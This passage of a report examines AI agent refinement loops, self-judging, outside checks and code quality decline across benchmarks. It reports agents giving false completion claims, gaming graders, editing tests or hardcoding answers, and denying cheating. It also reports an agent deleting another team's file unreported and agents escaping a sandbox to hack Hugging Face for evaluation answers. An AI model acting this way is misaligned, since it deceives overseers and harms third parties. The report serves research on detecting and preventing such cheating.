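The models did worse when both proposals answered the same question. They gave too much weight to how directly each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but only 18 pairs in the test share a question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. In a refinement loop, both versions always answer the same request, and they usually differ less in quality than two proposals that an expert scored two points apart.

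The human baseline is a limited guide because it measures agreement between researchers, and nobody ran the projects to find out which would succeed. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models gave a properly considered opinion, because the people had about ten minutes per proposal and the models used little reasoning and could not search the web.

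### Stopping too early, or not at all

An overly generous judge can also end a loop before the work is done. In this failure, called false completion, the agent reports success and the scaffold accepts the report.

Suppose an agent has to list every place in a large program where one user's data could leak to another. It writes a search script, but a bug makes the script return nothing, so the agent reports that the program is safe. If asked whether it is sure, the agent may only repeat the search. A better test is to plant a known leak and see whether the script finds it.

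Long tasks give a lenient judge more opportunities to stop too soon. Let h be the chance that a round completes the task, and e the chance that the judge accepts work that is still incomplete. If the judge always recognises complete work, the share of runs that end in false completion is

(1 − h)e / (h + (1 − h)e)

With h and e both at 10%, meaning the judge is wrong about unfinished work one time in ten, 47% of runs end too early. If the task is longer and h is 2%, the share rises to 83%, and even a judge with a 1% error rate would end a third of runs too early. This calculation assumes that verdicts are independent, but in practice a judge may miss the same fault every time or become more lenient as the conversation grows.

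An Anthropic engineer saw an agent test a music composition program and hand it over as finished, but the evaluator found that users could not move sections of a song along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. After another round, the record button still captured no sound. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also tended to stop work too early as its context filled, but Opus 4.5 mostly did not.

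A second model that decides when to stop is limited by the evidence it receives. The judge in Claude Code's goal command, for example, sees only the conversation. If the working agent writes that a feature works but shows no test, the judge cannot check the claim independently.

A strict judge can keep the loop running after the work is good enough, because a critic told to find another improvement will usually find something to change. Every unnecessary round costs money and may break something. In the web design experiment, pages tended to become more complex as the agent responded to criticism. A stricter standard makes the loop less likely to stop before the work is done but more likely to revise endlessly, so a scaffold also needs to limit the number of rounds and keep a copy of the best earlier version.

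### Separate and stronger judges

The usual reply to these problems is to have a different or more capable model do the judging, which the evidence supports up to a point. When Song and colleagues paired models of different sizes, a stronger judge produced a larger gap for the same writer. With the same judge, however, the gap shrank as the writer became more capable, because better models make errors that are harder to detect. A company can use its best model to check a cheaper one but has no stronger model to check its best model's work.

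Using several judges can also help if they make different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 20% of faults will both miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same faults. Song and colleagues had models judge answers in three ways and kept only the answers that passed all three. For the largest Qwen2 model, this combined filter raised accuracy by 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single method. But in larger models, the methods tended to help on the same questions, which leaves less to gain from combining them.

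Judges from different companies may share blind spots, since models learn from much of the same text and often from similar human preferences. A capable model can also learn to produce work that model judges like. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even where that differs from what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, not a measurement, but it describes the kind of error that another model judge would be least likely to catch.

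Some of an evaluator's blind spots come from the kinds of input it can't process. For the music program, the evaluator could check whether the buttons worked and the required features existed. It could not hear the music, so it gave the working agent little help in making a song sound better.

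## How far does a loop go when something outside the model checks the work?

A loop in which the model judges its own work may keep a bad revision or stop before the task is done. An outside check can prevent both, but passing some checks proves much more than passing others. The table ranks five kinds of check from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What may still be wrong |
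|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the stated assumptions | The formal statement may not express the intended theorem |
| Measured objective, such as running time | This version scored this well under these conditions | Anything the number leaves out |
| Test suite | The program works on the tested inputs | Its behaviour on all other inputs |
| Written feedback from a stronger model | The critic found no fault | The critic may have missed one |
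| Human comment | One person is satisfied | That person may have looked only briefly |

An outside check can determine which version a loop keeps and show the model what to change. Timing each version only helps with choosing which to keep. A colleague's comment mostly helps the model revise, and although it proves less than other checks, it may reveal that the loop is pursuing the wrong goal.

### When accurate feedback isn't enough

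*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how far models get when the check does both things almost perfectly. A solver model answered a question. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. If the solver was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The solver then tried again, with all its earlier answers and feedback in its context, for up to ten rounds. It retried only wrong answers, so it could not replace a right answer with a wrong one.

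All five solvers still levelled off below the target, which was the accuracy an ideal solver would reach by using all the feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. The best models finished 15% to 25% below the target on the 2024 AIME and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. Even the strongest solver, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, levelled off, although it started at around 50% on the AIME, compared with 20% to 35% for the others.

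Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that remained unsolved. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 96% of the time. The table shows the results for Claude 3.7 with extended thinking.

| Task | Solver did not use the feedback | Feedback was faulty | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
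| MMLU Pro | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

Some of these percentages describe very few questions. The AIME has only 30 problems, and the GPQA figures would fit six questions out of seven. The first column also combines two kinds of failure, because a solver may ignore a correct hint or try to follow it and fail. No model exceeded 20% after ten rounds on five-digit multiplication under altered rules. That looks more like an inability to follow the hints than a refusal to, especially as both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication.

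Multiple-choice questions give better evidence that models repeat rejected answers. When the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!", Llama 4 Maverick finished at about 86% on GPQA. Each question has four options, so ruling out each rejected option would have produced a score of 100% by the fourth attempt. Models often kept returning to the same one or two options. Detailed feedback raised Maverick's score to 96.5% on GPQA, and from about 47% to 73.3% on the AIME, so the content of the feedback matters a great deal even when the model is reliably told whether its answer is right.

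Raising the temperature each round helped little. Generating 25 answers in each round and discarding any that repeated an earlier mistake worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target on every dataset. Jiang and colleagues found no link between this shortfall and the solver's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Contextual drag remains a possible cause, since the context contained every earlier wrong answer. Different models got stuck on different questions, so handing a stuck problem to another model may help. The solvers date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models may well use feedback better.

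### Keeping the best version

When a check produces a number, the loop can use it to choose between versions. Let s(y) be the measured score of a version, bₜ the best version after t rounds, and yₜ₊₁ the next revision. The rule is:

bₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁ if s(yₜ₊₁) > s(bₜ), and otherwise bₜ

The best version's score can then never fall, even if most revisions are bad. A model that ruins the program in 99 rounds out of 100 still makes progress in the remaining round. This is the main advantage over a bare loop, which passes every bad revision on to the next round.

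The rule protects only the measured score, and a version can still win because of lucky noise. Among 100 equally good versions with normally distributed noise, the highest score averages about 2.5 standard deviations above their true score. Measuring the winner again on fresh data corrects the estimate.

The rule also doesn't prevent stalling. Suppose a program scores 70 and every small change makes it worse. A different design could reach 90 after three rounds of improvement, but its first draft scores 55, so the loop discards it before the second round. The program is stuck at a local best, meaning it is better than everything close to it but not the best possible.

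### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, set up a very simple search of this kind to improve the training of a small language model. The code guide *Autoresearch* describes the cycle:

1. The agent reads its instructions and thinks of a change, such as adding layers to the network.
2. It edits the training program and saves the edit.
3. It trains the small model for five minutes.
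4. It reads off the score and keeps the edit if the score improved. Otherwise it restores the previous program.

The score is the average number of bits the small model uses to encode each byte of text it has not trained on, so lower is better. The agent may edit only one file and is not allowed to change the evaluation. Training is limited to five minutes, so the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

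In one run on a single graphics processor, 126 experiments reduced the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, about 2.8%, according to the tutorial *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*. Adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that the run took 10.5 hours and that the largest single gain came from halving the amount of text the model processes before each update. In a longer run, Fortune (2026) reports, the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, about one for every 35 attempts. Together, these improvements shortened the training of a larger model by 11%.

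The result on the larger model matters more than the score, because changes the loop kept by luck are unlikely to help a different model. According to the tutorial, training the larger model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, took 2.02 hours before the changes and 1.80 hours after them.

Gains can still shrink quickly. A developer applied the method to an old research project, and according to a summary on daily.dev, 42 experiments in a day cut the main error measure by 54%. The biggest improvement came when the agent noticed a bug in how the program limited one of its settings. Later changes to the network's design and more speculative ideas added much less. A check lets the loop collect improvements safely, but how many are available depends on the starting program and the ideas the model can produce.

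### Searching with many programs at once

One remedy for a local best is to develop several designs in parallel. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system at Google DeepMind that does this. It works as follows:

1. A person writes an evaluation function, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. The person also supplies a starting program and marks the parts that the system may change.
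2. The system draws one program from its database to improve, and several others as inspiration.
3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material.
4. A model proposes edits, usually by naming a block of code and its replacement.
5. The evaluator runs the new program, starting with easy tests so that it can drop weak candidates cheaply.
6. The program and its scores go into the database, and the cycle starts again, with many cycles running at the same time.

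A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplied most of the proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. The database keeps good programs of different kinds instead of only the highest scorer, and it maintains several populations that develop mostly separately. In the earlier example, the new design that scores 55 could survive as the best program of its kind and get its three rounds of improvement.

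AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record, 49, came from a 1969 method. AlphaEvolve found the new scheme by improving a program that searches for such schemes, in a chain of 15 changes. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. Some improvements were tiny, such as lowering one bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

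A scheduling rule found by the system recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. The system also made a core operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training by 1%.

The researchers also tested a version without evolution, which gave the model the original program every time. With the same computing budget, it did clearly worse on both problems they tried. Revision worked better than independent attempts here, though the reverse was often true in the previous sections, probably because the evaluator reliably picked out the programs worth building on. Results also got worse when the researchers used only the small model, so the search did not make up for a weaker model.

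People did a lot besides writing the evaluator's code. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems and advised on how to set them up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Where the rounds go

Final scores show little about how such a search progresses. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, across four systems of the same general type and 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. Progress typically came in a few jumps followed by long flat stretches.

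The best program in a run was a median of six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in programming, so more than 90 of the 100 rounds produced a program that was neither the best one nor one of its ancestors. Even so, the best program typically appeared about three quarters of the way through a mathematics run and about halfway through a programming run. A user who stopped when progress first stalled would often have missed it.

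About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. This resembles the alternation between wordings in repeated paraphrasing, except that here the evaluator prevented the repetition from lowering the best score. The models also spent most of their effort on edits that seldom helped, most often adjusting numerical settings. Changing the program's structure, making it more efficient or bringing in an outside library was more likely to raise the score. Such waste may be acceptable when there is enough computing power for hundreds of rounds that each take little compute, but it is much harder to justify when every round takes an agent several hours.

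### A file compressor in ten rounds

In *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, Smith (2026) tried the idea on a problem that needs no special hardware. He had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a program that compresses files. The score was the total compressed size divided by the total original size. Decompression had to restore every file exactly, and compression and decompression could each take at most 300 seconds.

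The starting program only copied its input. In each of ten rounds, Smith cleared the agent's context and gave it the same request to review the code and try another improvement. He approved its plans without changing them. A round cost about $4 on average.

In the first round, the agent wrote a version of LZSS, a standard method that replaces repeated passages with short references to an earlier copy. It extended that method in the other nine rounds. The agent could see from the outside check whether its compressor had improved, but the procedure didn't prompt it to start again with another design. In Vals AI's *RSI Index*, which includes a compression task for newer models, the leading submissions combined several predictions of the next byte and adjusted them while reading the file. The files and budgets differ, so the comparison can't show how much Smith's agent lost by staying with its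 first idea.

The choice of score also affected what the agent did. Smith's largest file was around 150 megabytes. Making such a file 1% smaller saves 1.5 megabytes, more than the loop could save by shrinking a one-megabyte file to nothing. Averaging the compression achieved on each file would have given every file equal weight, and Smith expects the agent would then have taken a very different path. The score also did not reward speed below the 300-second limit, so a compressor for practical use would need a different score.

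### Proofs

Formal proofs suit a loop particularly well. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The model writes a proof and runs the checker. If a step fails, the checker reports where the proof failed and what still needs proving there. The model then repairs that step and tries again.

For example, a model proving that the sum of two even numbers is even might write the numbers as 2m and 2n but not show that their sum is twice a whole number. The checker reports that this step is unproved, and the model supplies the missing whole number, m + n. This feedback is as reliable as the answer key in *Feedback Friction*, and it doesn't require anyone to know the proof in advance.

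A long proof can consist of many smaller results, called lemmas, which the checker verifies separately. Once a lemma passes, later work on another lemma can't make it false. Suppose a proof needs 100 lemmas and the model has a 10% chance of proving each one in a round. The chance of proving them all in a single attempt is 0.1¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Proving them one at a time takes 1,000 rounds on average. This calculation assumes that someone has already found the right lemmas and that the model can prove each one. In research mathematics, finding such lemmas is often the hardest part.

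The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement is the one people care about. A model might prove a weaker theorem, or add an assumption that makes the problem easy. Mathematicians still have to read the statement and its assumptions, but the computer can check the steps of the proof for them.

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results of 2025 mostly concerned objects that a short program can test, such as an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions. By November 2026, a model had also helped to produce a complete Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. Lean's community certified it as correct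 the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof shows that a model can contribute to very long work when a computer can check every step. It doesn't show that the model could have done the work alone, because a mathematician guided the approach. A proof can also pass the checker without being concise. The computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) confirmed both the first version, which had 17 million lines, and one posted on 25 November, which had 76,000.

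### Research with a measurable goal

Measured goals have also let agents do some AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report that agents at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

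In *TASTE*, by contrast, models predicted experts' preferences between safety research proposals little better than chance. These results are compatible, because an agent that can measure a failure doesn't need to judge well which proposals are promising. It can try many and keep what works. The earlier result is therefore hard to extend to failures that nobody yet knows how to measure. Even when a failure can be measured, a lower failure rate on a test may mean only that the model behaves better in situations like the test.

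### Cheating the check

Any check that the model can pass without doing the work is open to reward hacking. An agent told to make the tests pass might write the expected answers into the program or edit the tests. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring version makes the problem worse, because it will keep a cheat that outscores a real improvement, and every later version will build on the cheat.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. The table combines the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news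 report.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The choice of model evidently matters a great deal, even among models from one company. Gray Swan also counts more than fooling a test as cheating. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

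Even a low rate of cheating adds up over a long loop. If a model cheats with probability h in each round, independently of the other rounds, the chance of at least one cheat in n rounds is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. For h = 0.8%, this is about 8% after ten rounds and 55% after a hundred. For h = 4.1%, the chances are about 34% and 98%. Most real rounds probably offer less opportunity to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios do, so these figures are only illustrative.

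Cheating rates also depend heavily on the situation. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told the agents that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round.

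Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. In any loop that shows the model its past attempts, a rejected cheat can influence the next attempt, like the wrong drafts in the previous sections. The scaffold should therefore remove the cheat from the record as well as reject it.

### Protected and hidden tests

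The simplest protection is to put the check where the agent can't change it, as Karpathy did with his evaluation code. A designer can also limit what the agent may edit. When AlphaEvolve sped up the core operation in Gemini's training, it could change how the program divided a matrix multiplication into pieces, but not the multiplication itself, so it couldn't gain speed by computing something else.

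Neither measure stops a program from fitting the visible tests too closely. To prevent that, the designer needs tests that the search doesn't use. Novikov and colleagues used half of the matrix sizes they had collected to guide AlphaEvolve and kept the other half for the final evaluation. They tested the scheduling rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after its release confirmed the gain. For another program, they compared each version with the original on random inputs during the search, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

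Pelleriti and colleagues show why private tests are worth using. They rescored the programs that had done best on public tests for competitive programming problems, this time using private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

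A hidden test also becomes less reliable with use, because each time its result decides which version survives, a little information about the test leaks into the search. It therefore works best as a final check. It also can't catch a requirement that its designer forgot. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) detects cheating directly by planting loopholes in programming tasks so that software can recognise when an agent uses one.

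Hiding the answers works only if the agent can't get to them. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

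## What happens to a codebase after many rounds of agent changes?

A test suite can keep a program working through many rounds of changes while the code becomes harder to work with. *The highest quality codebase* (Gricha, 2025) describes an extreme case in which the developer told Claude up to 200 times to act as a principal engineer (a very senior programmer) and improve the quality of an app's code. Claude had no memory of earlier rounds.

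The number of tests rose from about 700 to 5,369. A reader on the programmers' forum Hacker News said the code grew from 20,000 to 84,000 lines. Claude used few outside libraries and wrote more than 20,000 lines of its own utilities, which Gricha considered very hard to maintain. One utility returned its input unchanged, and another looked for obviously fake keys by checking how varied their characters were. The app still worked, with no new features and a few new bugs. But Claude had neglected the end-to-end tests, which run the whole app and were the most important for checking that it still worked.

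Many readers objected that such a vague goal was bound to fail. The prompt implied that something was wrong and gave Claude no way to answer that the code was good enough. One reader suggested adding "or tell me that it is already in an optimal state". Another reported that Claude cleans up code well when told to shorten it, reduce its dependencies and keep the integration tests working. The objection is plausible, since GPT-5.5 soon stopped editing abstracts when its instructions let it leave good sentences alone, and Woolf's vague prompts also produced features nobody had requested. But nobody reran the 200 rounds with a better prompt. The experiment also covers only one app and one instruction, whereas programmers usually have a purpose for each round, such as adding a feature.

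### A benchmark with new requirements in every round

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied this more usual situation. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. This is an agent loop with context resets and new requirements, quite different from Gricha's bare loop.

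In one problem, the agent must build a tool that searches source code. The first version finds text in Python files, and the second also handles JavaScript and C++. The third searches by the structure of the code, the fourth makes automatic corrections, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the first version will have to undo them in both the second and fifth versions.

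The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the internal design. It sees some examples but never the tests. A checkpoint passes the strict standard if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated standard leaves out the earlier tests, and the core standard counts only tests of behaviour that the specification mentions or shows explicitly.

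Orlanski and colleagues also measured two kinds of decline in the code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which is roughly one plus the number of points where the code branches. Each function f has a mass that also reflects its length in lines of code (SLOC):

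mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = total mass of functions with CC above 10 / total mass of all functions

For example, suppose a program has three functions:

| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Format the output | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Main function | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

Only the main function has a CC above 10, so erosion is 72/118, or about 0.61. If the agent handles the next requirement by adding eight branches and 28 lines to the main function, its mass rises to 20 × 8 = 160 and erosion rises to 160/206, or about 0.78. The cutoff is abrupt, so two fewer branches in the original main function would have reduced its CC to 10 and erosion to zero.

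Verbosity measures wasteful code:

Verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both / all lines of code

A set of 137 rules flags wasteful patterns, such as roundabout ways of building a list. Verbosity is the fraction of lines that are flagged, duplicated or both. If a 200-line program has 50 flagged lines and 40 duplicated ones, with 10 lines counted in both groups, its verbosity is 80/200 = 0.40.

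### How the code declined

None of the 15 models in the paper solved any problem from beginning to end. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints by the strict standard. Erosion increased in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Both are measured as shares, so they would not rise just because larger programs have more complex functions. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the first and the last.

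In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool whose main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, while its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent first used Python's standard module for reading command-line options, but later replaced it with hand-written code that repeated a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options. One shared function could have handled them all. Such copying drove the rise in verbosity across the benchmark, where duplication grew by 96% while the density of flagged patterns barely changed.

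Code written by people also gets worse over time, so Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks, at up to 30 points in each one's history.

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion increased over time | 77% | 53% |
| Verbosity increased over time | 75.5% | 68% |

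Agents' programs differ from the repositories far more in their levels of erosion, and especially verbosity, than in the shares that got worse. The paper also reports that erosion grew five times as fast per step in agents' programs, and verbosity nearly seven times as fast. Those ratios are harder to interpret because a checkpoint adds a feature to a small new program, whereas the gap between two sampled commits in a repository could contain a minor fix or years of work. A change of any given size also moves the average less in a large, mature codebase. Duplication can be deliberate, as in the popular library Transformers, which scores 0.45 for verbosity, slightly above the average agent, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

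### Whether newer models write cleaner code

Snorkel AI, a company that helped fund *SlopCode Bench*, publishes the benchmark's leaderboard, which lists 34 runs as of November 2026. The table shows some older and newer models, with the effort setting that controls how much they reason.

| Model and effort | Strict | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
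| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, high | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

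GPT-6 Astra has the best strict score, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is three checkpoints out of 196. Verbosity has clearly improved at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Astra's best figure is below the average for human repositories. Erosion has not improved consistently. OpenAI's newer models score worse on it than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion on the board, 0.79. Anthropic's newer models do better than their predecessors at extra high effort, but at medium effort Opus 5.5 has the same erosion as Opus 4.5, so some of the progress may come from more reasoning. The board does not include the latest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

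The verbosity figures need some caution. Snorkel AI listed the same GPT-5.5 run with a verbosity of 0.27 in June and 0.32 in November, so the scoring has evidently changed. For every run on the November board, the share of lines that the rules flag is also higher than the verbosity score, which should by definition include those lines. Erosion and verbosity are averages over a whole run, so the board can't show whether newer models' code declines more slowly or starts out cleaner.

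Even with a strict score of 16%, some of the failing programs may still be useful, because one missed edge case is enough to fail a checkpoint. It usually fails the later checkpoints too, since the test for it stays in the suite. An agent that gets each new stage exactly right 70% of the time, and never repairs an old fault, would pass only 0.7⁵, or 17%, of fifth checkpoints. The agents had to anticipate the edge cases without seeing any tests, and nobody reported bugs to them, whereas the multi-day builds described in the next section add independent testing. The standard prompt told the agent that it only needed to implement the specification, and didn't ask for readable code or for tidying between stages.

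### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as huge functions, needless defensive checks and variables used only once. With it, average erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT-5.3 Codex, from 0.51 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5. No newer model on the November board has a figure as low as 0.21. The other prompt, which asked the agent to plan first and refactor at the end, helped less.

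Both prompts mainly made the initial code cleaner. The code still got worse at about the same rate, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4 with the list of bad habits finished with cleaner code than it started with. The erosion figures are averages over all checkpoints, so the benefit of a cleaner start clearly lasted. But with the list, GPT-5.5's strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, a loss of 11 checkpoints. The prompts also raised costs by 12% on average.

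Giving agents regular measurements of their code had a much larger effect. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) sent agents a short report after each turn that changed the code. The report listed every changed function with a CC above 6 and asked the agent to simplify those functions. A comparison group received the same general instructions at the same moments but no measurements. With the instructions alone, final erosion on 35 SlopCodeBench problems was 0.43 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.53 for GLM-5.3 Flash, 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the measurements, all four ended below 0.01, and erosion stayed very low at every checkpoint. For Haiku, the instructions alone produced nearly all of the improvement, lowering erosion by 0.38 compared with no message.

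Much of this success came from splitting functions. In the earlier toy program, splitting the main function into two, with CCs of 6 and 7, would reduce erosion from 0.61 to zero without removing any branches. To check for this, Chapados and colleagues merged functions used only once back into the code that called them, both in the programs written with the report and in those written without it. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained. But total branching had also fallen by 14% to 21%, so the agents had simplified some of the code as well as rearranging it.

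The cleaner code was no more correct. When agents received reports on both complexity and untested lines, the share of hidden tests passed fell by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, though the 95% confidence interval (−3.6 to +0.1) includes zero. A different analysis of the same runs did find a small loss. Reports on untested lines alone made erosion worse for three of the four models, so an agent asked to improve one quality may again neglect another.

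*From Cosmetic to Structural*, another study from October 2026, raises a similar concern about vague requests, citing earlier research in which models without concrete refactoring goals defaulted to their own standards of clean code. That fits the behaviour of GPT-5.1, which pushed Java files towards the same style from different starting points.

### Refactoring and review between rounds

Programming teams often refactor or review code before adding the next feature. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both*, tested both practices over a longer series. Claude Opus 4.8 made 60 successive changes to the part of a sample web application that registers pet owners, starting each one with no memory of the one before. It worked in Spring, where an agent usually adds a new rule inside existing code, and in OfficeFloor,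 where it adds a new function to a pipeline. Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor. Each combination had ten runs, and the table shows averages over the last 12 changes.

| What happened at each change | Erosion, Spring | Erosion, OfficeFloor | Strict score, Spring | Strict score, OfficeFloor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change request only | 0.087 | 0.126 | 26.7% | 32.5% |
| Prompt asked for well-structured code | 0.048 | 0.043 | 10.8% | 5.0% |
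| One refactoring if the change graded badly | 0.044 | 0.058 | 30.8% | 16.7% |
| Prompt included the formula for structural cost | 0.008 | 0.023 | 3.3% | 27.5% |
| A second agent reviewed the change | 0.042 | 0.091 | 3.3% | 12.5% |

Every intervention lowered average erosion, but the strict score fell in seven of eight comparisons. In every condition, at least 98% of changes passed the tests for the current request, but the agents kept breaking rules they had implemented earlier. Runs tended to score either near zero or fairly high, so averages over ten runs are unreliable for ranking the interventions. The reviewer looked at structure and did not have the tests, so the result is weak evidence about how a reviewer who looks for bugs would perform.

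Giving the agent the formula also increased, as a side effect, the number of classes that Spring runs automatically, without an ordinary call in the code, from 3 to about 11 per run. Measures that follow calls through the program miss the logic in these classes. Total complexity in the finished programs varied by only 7% to 20% across all conditions, depending on the measure, so most of the tidying moved complexity around rather than removing it.

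Sagenschneider also criticizes the erosion measure for ignoring where the complexity is. Some of the 60 rules require algorithms with many branches, such as one that checks identification numbers for typing errors, and these count towards erosion even when the agent puts them in a separate function that nobody needs to change again. A long function that the agent has to edit for every new rule is probably a bigger problem. But spreading code out did not bring the expected benefits. When a new agent read the finished programs and tried to list their rules, it found slightly more of them in the Spring versions, where the code was more concentrated. Changes in Spring were also cheaper and faster.

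### Whether messy code makes the next change harder

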